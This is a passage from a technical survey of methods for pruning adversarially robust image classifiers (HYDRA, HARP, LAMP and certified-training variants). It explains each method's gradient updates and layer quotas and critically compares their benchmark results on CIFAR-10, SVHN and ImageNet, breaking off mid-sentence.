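Distillation accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the HSIC penalty adds less than a point. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of the network pruned with the ordinary loss falls to zero at both sparsities. Even a moderate amount of that loss harms robustness. When Jian and colleagues added it to PwoA on CIFAR-100, with the same weight as the HSIC term, clean accuracy at 75 per cent sparsity rose from 60.9 to 78.7 per cent, but robust accuracy fell from 32.6 to 2.8 per cent.

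Jian and colleagues trained HYDRA and the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues with increasing shares of adversarial examples to try to match PwoA's robust accuracy at 75 per cent sparsity. Where the two methods matched it, they needed 4 to 7 times as much training time as PwoA, and neither matched it on CIFAR-100. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HYDRA, which used the TRADES loss even on networks that had been adversarially trained in a different way. Jian and colleagues attribute part of HYDRA's weakness to this mismatch. The timings also leave out the adversarial training of the dense network, so PwoA saves time only for someone who already has such a network. PwoA was tested only up to 93.75 per cent sparsity, below the range where magnitude pruning does most of its damage.

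## Learning which weights to keep from the robust loss (HYDRA)

ADMM and PwoA both change the weights while selecting which ones to remove, which makes it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the mask and how much from the extra training. HYDRA separates the two by keeping the weights of a trained robust network fixed while it learns the mask by gradient descent on the robust loss. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning comes afterwards. Sehwag and colleagues designed HYDRA for sparsities from 90 to 99 per cent.

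### One score for every weight

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train the dense network adversarially for 100 passes over the data, then freeze its weights $\theta$.
2. Give each weight $\theta_j$ an importance score $s_j$, a real number that gradient descent can adjust.
3. For each batch of images, keep the weights in each layer whose scores have the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Attack this masked network with PGD and compute its loss on the attacked images.
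4. Update the scores of all weights, including those that are currently zero. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 20 passes over the data.
5. Fix the mask and fine-tune the kept weights adversarially for another 100 passes, starting from their trained values.

Sehwag and colleagues pruned the same share of weights from every layer to stop the method from concentrating its cuts on the large fully connected layers.

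The scores come from edge-popup, an algorithm that Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) developed for untrained networks in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* They left the weights at their random initial values and learned only which ones to keep. In a wide random network, they found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. An earlier method kept each weight with a learned probability, but random sampling almost never produces the same subnetwork twice, and they suspected that this made the gradients unstable. Edge-popup instead ranks the scores, so the mask at each step doesn't depend on random sampling.

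### The gradient of a score

Let $h(s_j)$ be 1 if weight $j$ is among those kept in its layer and 0 otherwise. The masked network then uses the weight $v_j = \theta_j\,h(s_j)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_j} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial v_j}\;\theta_j\; h'(s_j) .$$

The first factor, $g_j$, is the slope of the robust loss with respect to the masked weight. Backpropagation computes it even for a weight that is currently zero, because it depends only on the signal arriving at the connection and on how the loss responds to the next neuron's input. The last factor is the obstacle from the general pruning problem, because $h$ is flat everywhere except at the threshold.

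The straight-through estimator replaces $h'(s_j)$ with 1, as if the step function were the identity. The update for a step size $\alpha$ becomes

$$s_j \leftarrow s_j - \alpha\,\theta_j\,g_j .$$

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and describes the estimator as biased. Its sign is correct for a single layer of thresholded neurons, but this is not guaranteed across several layers. Pruning scores largely avoid that problem because the thresholds act on weights rather than on the signals between layers. The slope $g_j$ is exact for the current mask, and the approximation is used only once, at the end of the calculation.

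The product $\theta_j g_j$ estimates how much the robust loss would rise if weight $j$ went from zero to its trained value. When the product is negative, the weight lowers the loss and its score goes up, whether or not the mask currently includes it. If a removed weight would lower the loss on batch after batch, its score therefore rises until the weight re-enters the network. In ADMM, a removed weight's chance of returning depends only on the slope of the loss, because training can bring it back at any size. HYDRA can only bring it back at its trained value, so its chance also depends on the size of that value.

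In an example of one update, the layer has four weights, the mask keeps two of them, the scores start equal to the weights, and the step size is 0.5.

| Weight $\theta_j$ | Old score | Slope $g_j$ | $\theta_j g_j$ | New score | Kept before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.08 | 0.84 | yes / yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.425 | yes / no |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.16 | 0.48 | no / yes |
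| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | no / no |

The third weight replaces the second, even though it is smaller. To first order, dropping the second lowers the loss by 0.15 and restoring the third lowers it by 0.16, so the swap should reduce the loss by 0.31 in total.

Ramanujan and colleagues prove that, to first order, swapping one connection for another in this way lowers the loss. Suppose connection $i$ replaces connection $j$ at the same neuron. Its score was lower than $j$'s before the update and is higher afterwards, so the update must have raised it relative to $j$'s, which means that $\theta_i g_i < \theta_j g_j$. The swap changes the loss by about $\theta_i g_i - \theta_j g_j$, which is negative. The proof covers one swap on one batch and ignores second-order terms, even though switching a weight on or off is not a small change. With the robust loss, the proof has a further gap, because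 the next attack targets the new mask and may find a weakness that the old mask did not have.

For negative weights, the gradient needs one more factor. HYDRA ranks scores by absolute value and gives each one the same initial sign as its weight, so the derivative of $|s_j|$ multiplies the gradient by the sign of $s_j$. For a weight of −0.4 with a slope of 0.4, the score then moves from −0.4 to −0.48, which raises the weight's rank. Without the factor, the score would move to −0.32 and the weight would fall in the ranking even though it is useful.

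The linear classifier used earlier has a weight of −2 on a pixel that is nearly always black. On clean images where the pixel is black, the loss has zero slope with respect to this weight, so training on a clean loss would not lower the weight's high starting score. Under attack, if the loss is the negative of the classifier's score, $\theta_j g_j$ is 0.06 on every such image, and training gradually lowers the weight's score until it is no longer among the weights kept.

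### Starting from the magnitude mask

Ramanujan and colleagues started their scores at random. Sehwag and colleagues start them from the trained weights. For layer $i$, with weights $\theta_i$,

$$s_i^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}_i}} \times \frac{\theta_i}{\max|\theta_i|} ,$$

where the fan-in is the number of inputs to each neuron, or the filter's area times the number of input channels.

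Within a layer, each initial score is the weight multiplied by the same positive number, so ranking the scores by absolute value gives the same order as ranking the weights. The first mask is therefore the one that magnitude pruning would choose with the same share removed from each layer. HYDRA then updates the scores to reduce the robust loss, and the mask changes only where those updates change the ranking.

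The scaling determines how easily updates can change the mask, but it has no effect on the first mask. In a layer with 3 by 3 filters and 512 input channels, the fan-in is 4,608 and the largest starting score is 0.036. Without the square-root factor, that score would be 1, and the same gradient step would be 28 times smaller relative to it. When Sehwag and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 at 99 per cent sparsity, before any fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 31.6 per cent without the factor and 35.8 per cent with it. The choice of constant seems to matter little. Replacing the 6 with 4 or 10 gave 35.7 per cent, and the other values between 2 and 14 gave 33.2 to 35.2 per cent in no clear order.

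Starting from the trained weights makes a much larger difference. The table gives the robust accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. The dense network has a robust accuracy of 51.9 per cent.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores, scaled start | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |
| Magnitude pruning | 47.7 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| Learned scores, four random starts | 44.8–45.2 | 42.1–42.5 | 36.4–36.8 |
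| Compact network trained from scratch | 45.6 | 42.3 | 24.6 |

With random starts, learning the scores is worse than plain magnitude pruning at 90 and 95 per cent sparsity. At 99 per cent it is about 2.5 points better, and the scaled start adds another 5. Compared with training from scratch, random starts are slightly worse at 90 per cent and about 12 points better at 99 per cent. Sehwag and colleagues describe them as worse than training from scratch, which is true only at 90 per cent.

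HYDRA attributes the failure of random starts to the scores receiving much smaller gradients throughout the 20 passes. This measurement doesn't explain why the gradients are small. A likely reason is that a random mask at 99 per cent sparsity removes nearly everything the dense network learned, so few of the remaining connections carry a useful signal. *Ex uno plures* (2021), by a different group working with ordinary networks, splits one trained model into several subnetworks and also favours normalised trained weights over random starting scores.

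The strong dependence on the starting point also means the search is local. If gradient descent on the scores could find the best mask from any starting point, the first and third rows of the table would match.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with magnitude pruning on VGG-16 and on WRN-28-4, a wide 28-layer network with 6 million weights. Each entry lists robust accuracy for magnitude pruning first, then for HYDRA.

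| Network and data | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 51.9 | 47.7 → 49.5 | 45.2 → 48.7 | 34.1 → 41.7 |
| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 53.8 → 55.2 | 48.8 → 54.2 | 36.1 → 47.3 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 53.5 | 51.5 → 52.4 | 50.4 → 51.7 | 29.0 → 46.8 |
| WRN-28-4, SVHN | 60.1 | 59.4 → 62.8 | 53.4 → 59.8 | 45.3 → 52.4 |

HYDRA is ahead in all twelve cases, and in every row the gain is larger at 99 per cent sparsity than at 90 or 95. Clean accuracy usually improves as well. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 99 per cent sparsity, it rises from 63.2 to 73.2 per cent. The one exception is WRN-28-4 on SVHN at 99 per cent, where clean accuracy is 0.6 points lower. On the same network at 90 per cent, HYDRA exceeds the dense network's robust accuracy by 2.7 points.

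Pruning with HYDRA still reduces robust accuracy substantially. When sparsity rises from 95 to 99 per cent, the robust accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 falls by 7 points with HYDRA and by 11 with magnitude pruning. The results come without repeated runs, so differences of a point or less at 90 per cent sparsity mean little. Robust accuracy was measured using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Under AutoAttack, it fell from 51.9 to 48.3 per cent for the dense VGG-16 and from 48.7 to 44.8 per cent for the network at 95 per cent sparsity, so PGD overestimated the robustness of both by a similar amount.

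Sehwag and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks with about 500,000 extra images labeled by a model, which raises robust accuracy considerably. Both rules in the table started from the same dense networks, so the comparison between them is fair, but the absolute figures are not comparable with those of methods that used only the standard 50,000 training images.

Quantising the finished 99 per cent sparse VGG-16 to 8 bits lowered its clean accuracy by only half a point. The effect on robustness is harder to judge because rounding leaves PGD without usable gradients. Sehwag and colleagues therefore used the gradient-free Square Attack and measured robust accuracies of 52.4 per cent at 12 bits and 65.4 per cent at 6 bits. The figure was probably higher at 6 bits because coarser rounding weakened the attack, not because the network was more robust.

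### A matched comparison with ADMM

Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues, using that method's adversarial training, architecture and pretrained VGG-16, with no extra images. The dense network had 79.4 per cent clean accuracy and 44.2 per cent robust accuracy.

| Sparsity | ADMM, clean / robust | HYDRA, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76.3 / 44.4 | 76.6 / 45.1 |
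| 95% | 72.9 / 43.6 | 74.0 / 44.7 |
| 99% | 55.2 / 34.1 | 59.9 / 37.9 |

Up to 95 per cent sparsity, HYDRA and ADMM are about a point apart and neither loses much robustness. At 99 per cent sparsity, HYDRA leads by 3.8 points of robust accuracy. ADMM's 34.1 per cent can't be compared directly with the identical figure for magnitude pruning in the earlier tables, because the magnitude-pruned network started from a dense one with 51.9 per cent.

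Tests at 99 per cent sparsity on six more architectures support the same conclusion. HYDRA's lead in robust accuracy was 2.9 points on ResNet-34, 5.5 on ResNet-18 and 6.3 on GoogleNet. On MobileNet-v2, a network designed to be small, ADMM training failed and ended at 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, while HYDRA reached 26.4 per cent. The failure may be due more to the run's settings than to the method, so the other architectures are better evidence.

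HYDRA also needs fewer passes than ADMM. It uses 20 passes for pruning and 220 in total, including pretraining and fine-tuning, which is 1.1 times as many as magnitude pruning. ADMM uses 100 passes for pruning and 300 in total, or 1.36 times as many as HYDRA.

The method may need fewer than 20 passes. When Sehwag and colleagues varied the number from one to a hundred, five were enough for most of the gain. The amount of data matters more. At 99 per cent sparsity, learning the scores from a few images was hardly better than magnitude pruning. The improvement began at about 5,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, and kept growing with more images. This fits how the scores work, since a weight should rise in the ranking only if it helps against attacks on many different images.

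### Which weights it removes

Histograms of the weights that HYDRA keeps at 99 per cent sparsity show the pattern described earlier. HYDRA prunes some large weights and keeps smaller ones instead, but it still prunes most of the weights closest to zero.

Sehwag and colleagues read this last observation as evidence from gradient descent that the smallest weights are unnecessary, but the score update could also explain it. A small weight starts with a low score, and that score changes slowly because its gradient, $\theta_j g_j$, is proportional to the weight. If the fourth weight in the worked example had the third's slope of −0.4, its score would rise by 0.02 per step and take 20 steps to pass 0.48, a level the third weight's score reached in one. The method is therefore biased against small weights at the start and in every update. The histograms can show that some large weights are dispensable,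 but they are weak evidence that the tiny ones are.

The same search also works on a network without any robustness. Sehwag and colleagues searched a VGG-16 trained only on clean images and found a subnetwork that kept half the weights at their original values and had 43.5 per cent robust accuracy.

### Pruning under certified training

Adversarial training does not prove that a stronger attack would fail. Certified training aims to provide such a proof by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss. An image counts towards certified accuracy only if a calculation shows that no permitted change alters the network's prediction. HYDRA requires only the loss's gradient, so it can use this upper bound in place of the adversarial loss. Sehwag and colleagues tried three versions of certified training, all with permitted changes limited to 2/255.

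CROWN-IBP relies on interval bound propagation, or IBP. Instead of a single value, each pixel has an interval with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$, and a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns these into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r .$$

The image is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class. The intervals are wider than necessary, so training adds tighter linear bounds at first, then gradually switches to intervals alone. MixTrain also uses linear bounds and mixes the certified loss with the ordinary loss.

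The third version, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. This answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to stay the same under any change to the image whose total length, $\|\delta\|_2$, is small enough. Sehwag and colleagues used a limit of 110/255, roughly the length of a change of 2/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

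Pruning might even make a network easier to certify. By the equation for $r'$, setting entries of $W$ to zero can only shrink $r'$, so a sparse network passes on narrower intervals. The table gives certified accuracy for magnitude pruning and then for HYDRA. Even the large CNN has only 2.46 million weights, and the small one has 0.21 million, because CROWN-IBP and MixTrain did not work on bigger networks.

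| Training and network | Data | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 61.1 | 59.6 → 60.7 | 56.8 → 59.9 | 44.1 → 54.4 |
| | SVHN | 60.1 | 59.9 → 59.9 | 59.8 → 59.3 | 51.9 → 58.6 |
| CROWN-IBP, large CNN | CIFAR-10 | 45.5 | 46.9 → 47.0 | 46.1 → 46.2 | 34.6 → 39.4 |
| | SVHN | 47.1 | 48.5 → 48.9 | 47.2 → 47.6 | 38.2 → 42.8 |
| CROWN-IBP, small CNN | CIFAR-10 | 42.0 | 42.4 → 42.9 | 40.3 → 40.0 | 17.3 → 29.5 |
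| | SVHN | 40.8 | 40.3 → 40.6 | 34.8 → 36.7 | 19.6 → 19.6 |
| MixTrain, large CNN | CIFAR-10 | 47.7 | 47.1 → 49.6 | 39.3 → 45.3 | 25.8 → 35.3 |
| | SVHN | 56.9 | 57.0 → 57.9 | 19.6 → 53.7 | 19.6 → 19.6 |

With CROWN-IBP, HYDRA barely improves on magnitude pruning until sparsity reaches 99 per cent. Its average gain at 90 and 95 per cent is 0.4 points, and on the small CNN for CIFAR-10 it does slightly worse at 95 per cent. At 90 per cent sparsity, most of these networks can be certified on more images than their dense versions, as the narrower intervals would suggest, but magnitude pruning achieves nearly the same. With smoothing, HYDRA does not help for VGG-16 on SVHN at 90 and 95 per cent.

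A value of 19.6 per cent means that training failed and the network gives the same answer for every image. Neither rule prevented this on SVHN at 99 per cent sparsity for the small CNN with CROWN-IBP or MixTrain, or for the large CNN with MixTrain. That sparsity leaves the small CNN about 2,100 weights. The largest gain in the table, 34.1 points for MixTrain on SVHN, comes from a case where training failed with magnitude pruning but not with HYDRA. The advantage is real, but without this case MixTrain's average gain over all its tests would be 6.5 points instead of 8.8.

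Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) later retested HYDRA against magnitude pruning in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* and found magnitude pruning slightly ahead. They trained a seven-layer network with a faster form of CROWN-IBP and checked its robustness with a more exact verifier. They removed a fifth of the remaining weights at a time, reset the others to their initial values and trained again, up to 16 times. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 43.0 per cent for the dense network, 48.3 with HYDRA's masks and 50.1 with magnitude masks. Magnitude pruning also led on SVHN, by 67.3 to 66.3 per cent, and the two methods were nearly equal on FashionMNIST.

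This conflicts with HYDRA's results less than it seems. The best networks on CIFAR-10 kept 11 to 13 per cent of their weights, close to the sparsity at which Sehwag and colleagues had also found no difference under CROWN-IBP. Resetting the weights also discards the trained values for which HYDRA chose its mask. Because the verifier is slow, Li and colleagues tested only 200 images per dataset. The 1.8-point gap on CIFAR-10 therefore amounts to three or four images, although they averaged over five runs. Still, the re-test shows that learned scores have no general advantage under certified training at moderate sparsity.

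Li and colleagues also give a second reason why pruning helps certification. A ReLU, the usual unit in these networks, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. If the interval at its input lies entirely on one side of zero, the verifier can treat the unit as linear. If it crosses zero, the unit is unstable, and the verifier must either use a loose bound or examine both cases separately. Sparser networks generally had fewer unstable units. Adding a penalty on instability, with lower limit $l$ and upper limit $u$ for each unit,

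$$-\tanh\!\big(1 + l\,u/\gamma^2\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the scale of the channel in the preceding normalisation layer, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 51.2 per cent with magnitude masks and 49.0 with HYDRA's. For certification, then, a loss that targets the verifier's weak point improved the result more than learning the mask did.

According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), the leading certified training methods still build on interval bounds, but some, such as SABR (2023), pass only a smaller part of the permitted region through the network. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) describes CACTUS, which prepares a network for compression during certified training. In that paper's pruning tests, CACTUS beat both SABR and the instability penalty in all but one comparison, although SABR was better before pruning. HYDRA's certified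 accuracies predate these methods, so they are most useful for comparing HYDRA with magnitude pruning.

### How much of the method is new

The NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of Sehwag and colleagues' paper mostly praised its experiments and questioned its originality. Two called the contribution incremental. One of them saw it as a straightforward combination of edge-popup with a robust loss, and kept that view after reading the rebuttal. The other argued that only the initialisation was new and that nobody had explained why it worked.

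Sehwag and colleagues answer that edge-popup had a different goal, which was to find accurate subnetworks in random networks at around 50 per cent sparsity, using clean images and no fine-tuning. HYDRA starts from trained networks, works with several robust objectives, fine-tunes the result and reaches up to 99 per cent sparsity. Their ablation is the strongest evidence for their case. Without the scaled initialization, the combination that the reviewers considered obvious performs worse than magnitude pruning at 90 and 95 per cent sparsity, so the method's usefulness depends on its one new component. The meta-reviewer similarly called the idea simple and its validation thorough, but asked for the strongest baseline throughout.

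A third reviewer noted that networks with higher clean accuracy in these tests mostly had higher robust accuracy too, so HYDRA might simply be a better pruning method, with no special benefit from the robust loss. HYDRA also improves on magnitude pruning with ordinary training, which gives this explanation some support. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 99 per cent sparsity, learning the scores from the clean loss raised clean accuracy from 86.1 per cent with magnitude pruning to 90.4 per cent.

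The reviewer asked for experiments that separate the effect of the pruning rule from that of the loss. The most direct experiment would be to learn one mask from the clean loss and another from the robust loss on the same robust network, then fine-tune both pruned networks adversarially. The paper does not include this experiment. Its comparisons show that learned scores beat magnitude pruning at high sparsity, but not how much of the 7.6-point gain on VGG-16 comes from using attacked images to choose the mask.

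## Learning how much to remove from each layer (HARP)

HYDRA learns which weights to keep, but like the ADMM method, it removes the same share of every layer. Layers in one network can differ in size by a factor of more than a thousand, so removing an equal share from each can leave a small layer with almost no weights. Zhao and Wressnegger present HARP in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2023). It learns how much to remove from each layer together with the scores that determine which weights in that layer to keep.

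### What equal sparsity does to a small layer

Take two layers of VGG-16. The input layer has 64 filters and only 1,728 weights, because it reads just three colour channels. A late convolutional layer has 512 filters with 512 input channels each, which makes 2,359,296 weights. At 99.9 per cent sparsity, the two layers together may keep 2,361 weights. The budget can be spent evenly or unevenly:

| | Input layer keeps | Late layer keeps |
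|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 (0.1%) | 2,359 (0.1%) |
| Unequal shares | 173 (10%) | 2,188 (0.093%) |

If the input layer keeps only two weights, at most two of its 64 filters respond to the image, and the rest of the network receives only their output. Keeping 173 weights there instead means removing only 7 per cent of the weights that the late layer would otherwise keep.

Something close to the first row happened when BCS-P, a method that chooses its mask during training, pruned VGG-16 to 99.9 per cent sparsity on CIFAR-10. It kept two of the 1,728 weights in the input layer, and the network did no better than random guessing. When Zhao and Wressnegger started BCS-P from unequal shares calculated with a formula called LAMP, the same network reached 43.8 per cent clean accuracy and 30.3 per cent robust accuracy under 10-step PGD.

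Any mask that removes the same share of every layer also meets the overall budget, so the best mask under that budget is at least as good as the best equal-share mask. It is harder to find because the search must also choose how much to remove from each layer.

### Heracles, the forerunner

*Non-Uniform Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao, Königl and Wressnegger, 2022) finds the share of each layer to keep by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts them according to a numerical reward. The method, Heracles, goes through the network layer by layer and picks each share based on factors such as the layer's size and the remaining budget. It then prunes by magnitude. The reward is the sum of clean and robust accuracy, which Heracles measures for CIFAR-10 on 5,000 held-out training images. After 100 random attempts and 300 guided ones, ADMM or HYDRA uses the resulting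 shares instead of equal ones.

The gains were modest for single weights. On three CIFAR-10 networks at 99 per cent sparsity, the new shares raised HYDRA's robust accuracy under 10-step PGD by 1.0 to 2.3 points and ADMM's by 0.5 to 1.9. Accuracy changed little at 90 per cent sparsity. Heracles helped much more when it removed whole channels. With half of VGG-16's channels kept, it raised HYDRA's robust accuracy from 39.8 to 47.1 per cent. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the best shares for single weights are often close to equal across layers.

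### One quota per layer

HARP replaces the trial and error with gradient descent. Each layer $l$ gets a compression quota $r_l$, which can be any real number, and a sigmoid function $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ turns it into the share of weights that the layer keeps:

$$a_l = a_{\min} + (1 - a_{\min})\,\sigma(r_l) .$$

The lower limit $a_{\min}$ is a tenth of $a_t$, the target share for the whole network. At 99 per cent sparsity, $a_t$ is 0.01, so every layer keeps between 0.1 and 100 per cent of its weights. The limit is meant to stop layers from disappearing, but it does little for small ones. At 99.9 per cent sparsity, it guarantees VGG-16's input layer only 0.17 of a weight, so whether that layer survives depends on its quota.

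Within each layer, HARP uses importance scores $s$ with the same scaled starting values as HYDRA. The mask $m$ keeps the share $a_l$ of weights with the highest scores. (The printed formula compares signed scores, but the starting order is supposed to follow weight magnitude, which requires absolute values.) With $N$ weights in the network, the full problem is

$$\min_{r,\,s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big] + \gamma\, \max\Big\{\frac{\|m\|_0}{a_t N} - 1,\; 0\Big\} .$$

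The minimum runs over quotas and scores only. The schedule is HYDRA's, with 20 passes for this search and 100 for fine-tuning.

The second term measures how far the number of weights kept exceeds the target. If the target is one weight in a hundred, a network that keeps ten in a hundred has a penalty of 9, and one that keeps two in a hundred has a penalty of 1. At or below the target, the penalty is zero, so pruning further doesn't reduce it. Because the penalty counts weights regardless of their layer, removing one percentage point of the late layer in the example lowers it 1,365 times as much as removing one percentage point of the input layer. Keeping more of a small layer therefore adds little to the penalty.

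### How the gradient reaches a quota

Quotas face the same obstacle as scores, since the mask changes only in jumps, and HARP uses the straight-through estimator for both. It updates each score with HYDRA's estimate $\theta_j g_j$ of how much weight $j$ raises the robust loss, and it combines these estimates over a layer to update the quota:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_l} \approx \big\langle \theta_j\, g_j \big\rangle_{j \in l}\; (1-a_{\min})\,\sigma(r_l)\,\big(1-\sigma(r_l)\big) .$$

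The angle brackets most naturally stand for the average over the layer's weights. If this average is negative, the layer's weights on the whole lower the robust loss, and gradient descent raises the quota. If it is positive, the quota falls. The factors after the brackets are the slope of the share $a_l$. This slope is small near both ends of the share's range, so a nearly empty or nearly full layer changes slowly. The penalty's gradient also pushes the quotas down as long as the network is over budget.

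This approximation is cruder than the one for scores. Raising a quota slightly restores only the weights just below the cut, but the average covers all the weights in the layer, most of which would stay kept or pruned either way. A layer whose few kept weights are vital could therefore receive a larger quota even if those just below the cut were useless, though only experiments can show whether this matters.

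### A penalty weight that rises in steps

For a target of 1 per cent, HARP starts every layer at 10 per cent. The network is then far above the target, with a penalty of 9, but at $\gamma = 0.01$ this adds only 0.09 to the loss, so the quotas and scores can respond mainly to the attacks at first. HARP raises $\gamma$ in steps of 0.01 until the network meets the target, which happened at $\gamma = 0.11$ for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. It then uses the remaining passes to search for a more robust mask at that value of $\gamma$.

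The step size must be chosen with some care. When Zhao and Wressnegger tried to prune VGG-16 to 99.9 per cent sparsity, steps of 0.001 were too small to reach the target, and steps of 1.0 limited the improvement in accuracy. They needed steps of 0.1 for ImageNet.

HARP is much less sensitive to its starting quotas than HYDRA is to its starting scores. Starting from either of two unequal allocations instead of equal shares changed the final robust accuracy by at most about 0.3 points.

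On VGG-16, HARP learns to remove less from the first six convolutional layers and the last fully connected one, and compensates by removing more from the layers in between. Smaller penalty steps strengthen this pattern. On ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, it also removes less from the early layers and the final one.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with a bound of 8/255, for networks trained with PGD. For SVHN, whose classes differ in size, the figures are averages over the ten classes.

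| Network and data | Dense | Sparsity | ADMM | HYDRA | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.9 / 45.3 | 99% | 71.4 / 37.6 | 75.5 / 40.9 | 80.1 / 45.6 |
| | | 99.9% | 26.4 / 18.8 | 34.6 / 24.0 | 63.8 / 34.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 79.7 / 42.1 | 99% | 62.3 / 32.2 | 67.3 / 36.2 | 78.2 / 42.5 |
| | | 99.9% | 21.3 / 16.3 | 23.4 / 19.7 | 59.4 / 32.2 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 91.9 / 43.6 | 99% | 84.3 / 35.5 | 88.7 / 42.4 | 90.7 / 42.1 |
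| | | 99.9% | 10.0 / 10.0 | 36.0 / 16.5 | 81.6 / 34.3 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 91.4 / 43.6 | 99% | 76.3 / 27.4 | 85.6 / 36.2 | 89.0 / 42.4 |
| | | 99.9% | 10.0 / 10.0 | 21.8 / 12.0 | 80.3 / 32.5 |

At 99 per cent sparsity on CIFAR-10, HARP matches the robust accuracy of the dense network and loses 1.5 to 2.8 points of clean accuracy. The comparison may slightly favour pruning, since the dense network did not get the 100 extra passes of adversarial training. At 99.9 per cent, HARP loses about 10 points of robust accuracy, while networks pruned by an equal share in each layer are close to useless.

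The exception in the table is ResNet-18 on SVHN at 99 per cent sparsity, where HYDRA is level with HARP. With the TRADES loss, HYDRA leads on the same network by 40.7 per cent to 36.4. Under 10-step PGD, HARP leads instead, by 57.8 per cent to 49.1. PGD overestimates the robustness of HARP's network by more than 21 points, so PGD results on SVHN are a poor basis for ranking the two methods.

Robust accuracy remains low on ImageNet, even with the easier perturbation bound of 4/255. The dense ResNet-50 had 28.8 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Pruning with HARP reduced this to 22.6 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity and 11.2 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity, while HYDRA reduced it to 19.9 and 10.1 per cent.

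### Quotas and scores separately

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested each half of the method alone on CIFAR-10. When they learned only the quotas, the scores kept their starting values, which amounts to magnitude pruning with a learned share for each layer. When they learned only the scores, every layer lost the same share. They measured robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack.

| Network | Sparsity | Quotas only | Scores only | Both |
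|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99% | 76.4 / 46.6 | 72.1 / 43.7 | 80.3 / 50.4 |
| | 99.9% | 41.7 / 27.5 | 57.7 / 35.9 | 64.0 / 39.4 |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 76.2 / 46.7 | 65.1 / 39.8 | 78.5 / 48.7 |
| | 99.9% | 36.8 / 28.0 | 50.3 / 34.0 | 59.1 / 37.4 |

At 99 per cent sparsity, learning how many weights to keep in each layer helps more than learning which ones to keep. At 99.9 per cent, learning which ones helps more, but there is reason to doubt this result. The version that learns only which weights to keep is, as described, nearly the same method as HYDRA, yet HYDRA's accuracy under the same attack was only 26.3 per cent on ResNet-18 and 20.6 per cent on VGG-16. It is unclear why the two methods' results differ. Learning only how many weights to keep would still beat those HYDRA figures. The ResNet-18 results for two other training losses cannot settle the question, because the printed values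 at 99.9 per cent sparsity are identical to those at 99 per cent, evidently a copying error.

### LAMP: layer shares from a formula

HARP attacks the network for 20 passes to find each layer's quota. LAMP (layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning) computes the quotas from the weights alone, in the time it takes to sort them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2020) developed LAMP for ordinary networks in *Layer-adaptive Sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* and tested only clean accuracy.

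Sort the weights $W_1, W_2, \dots$ of a layer from the smallest absolute value to the largest. The LAMP score of weight $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u) = \frac{W_u^2}{\sum_{v \ge u} W_v^2} ,$$

its square divided by the sum of its own square and those of all larger weights in the layer. LAMP then removes the weights with the lowest scores anywhere in the network until it reaches the target sparsity.

Suppose one layer has two weights, another has four, and the network may keep four in total:

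| Layer | Weight | Square | Sum from this weight up | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 | yes |
| A | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.31 | yes |
| B | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | yes |
| B | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 0.39 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 0.18 | no |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.11 | no |

A single magnitude threshold for the whole network would keep all of layer B and delete layer A, which would disconnect the network. LAMP keeps two weights in each layer. Within a layer, a larger weight always has a higher score, so LAMP still removes the smallest weights first and changes only how many each layer keeps. The largest weight in every layer gets the maximum score of 1, which protects each layer from being emptied.

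The formula comes from a bound on how much pruning can change the network's output. For a fully connected network and any input of length at most 1, replacing the weights $W^{(i)}$ of layer $i$ with a pruned version $\widetilde W^{(i)}$ changes the output by at most

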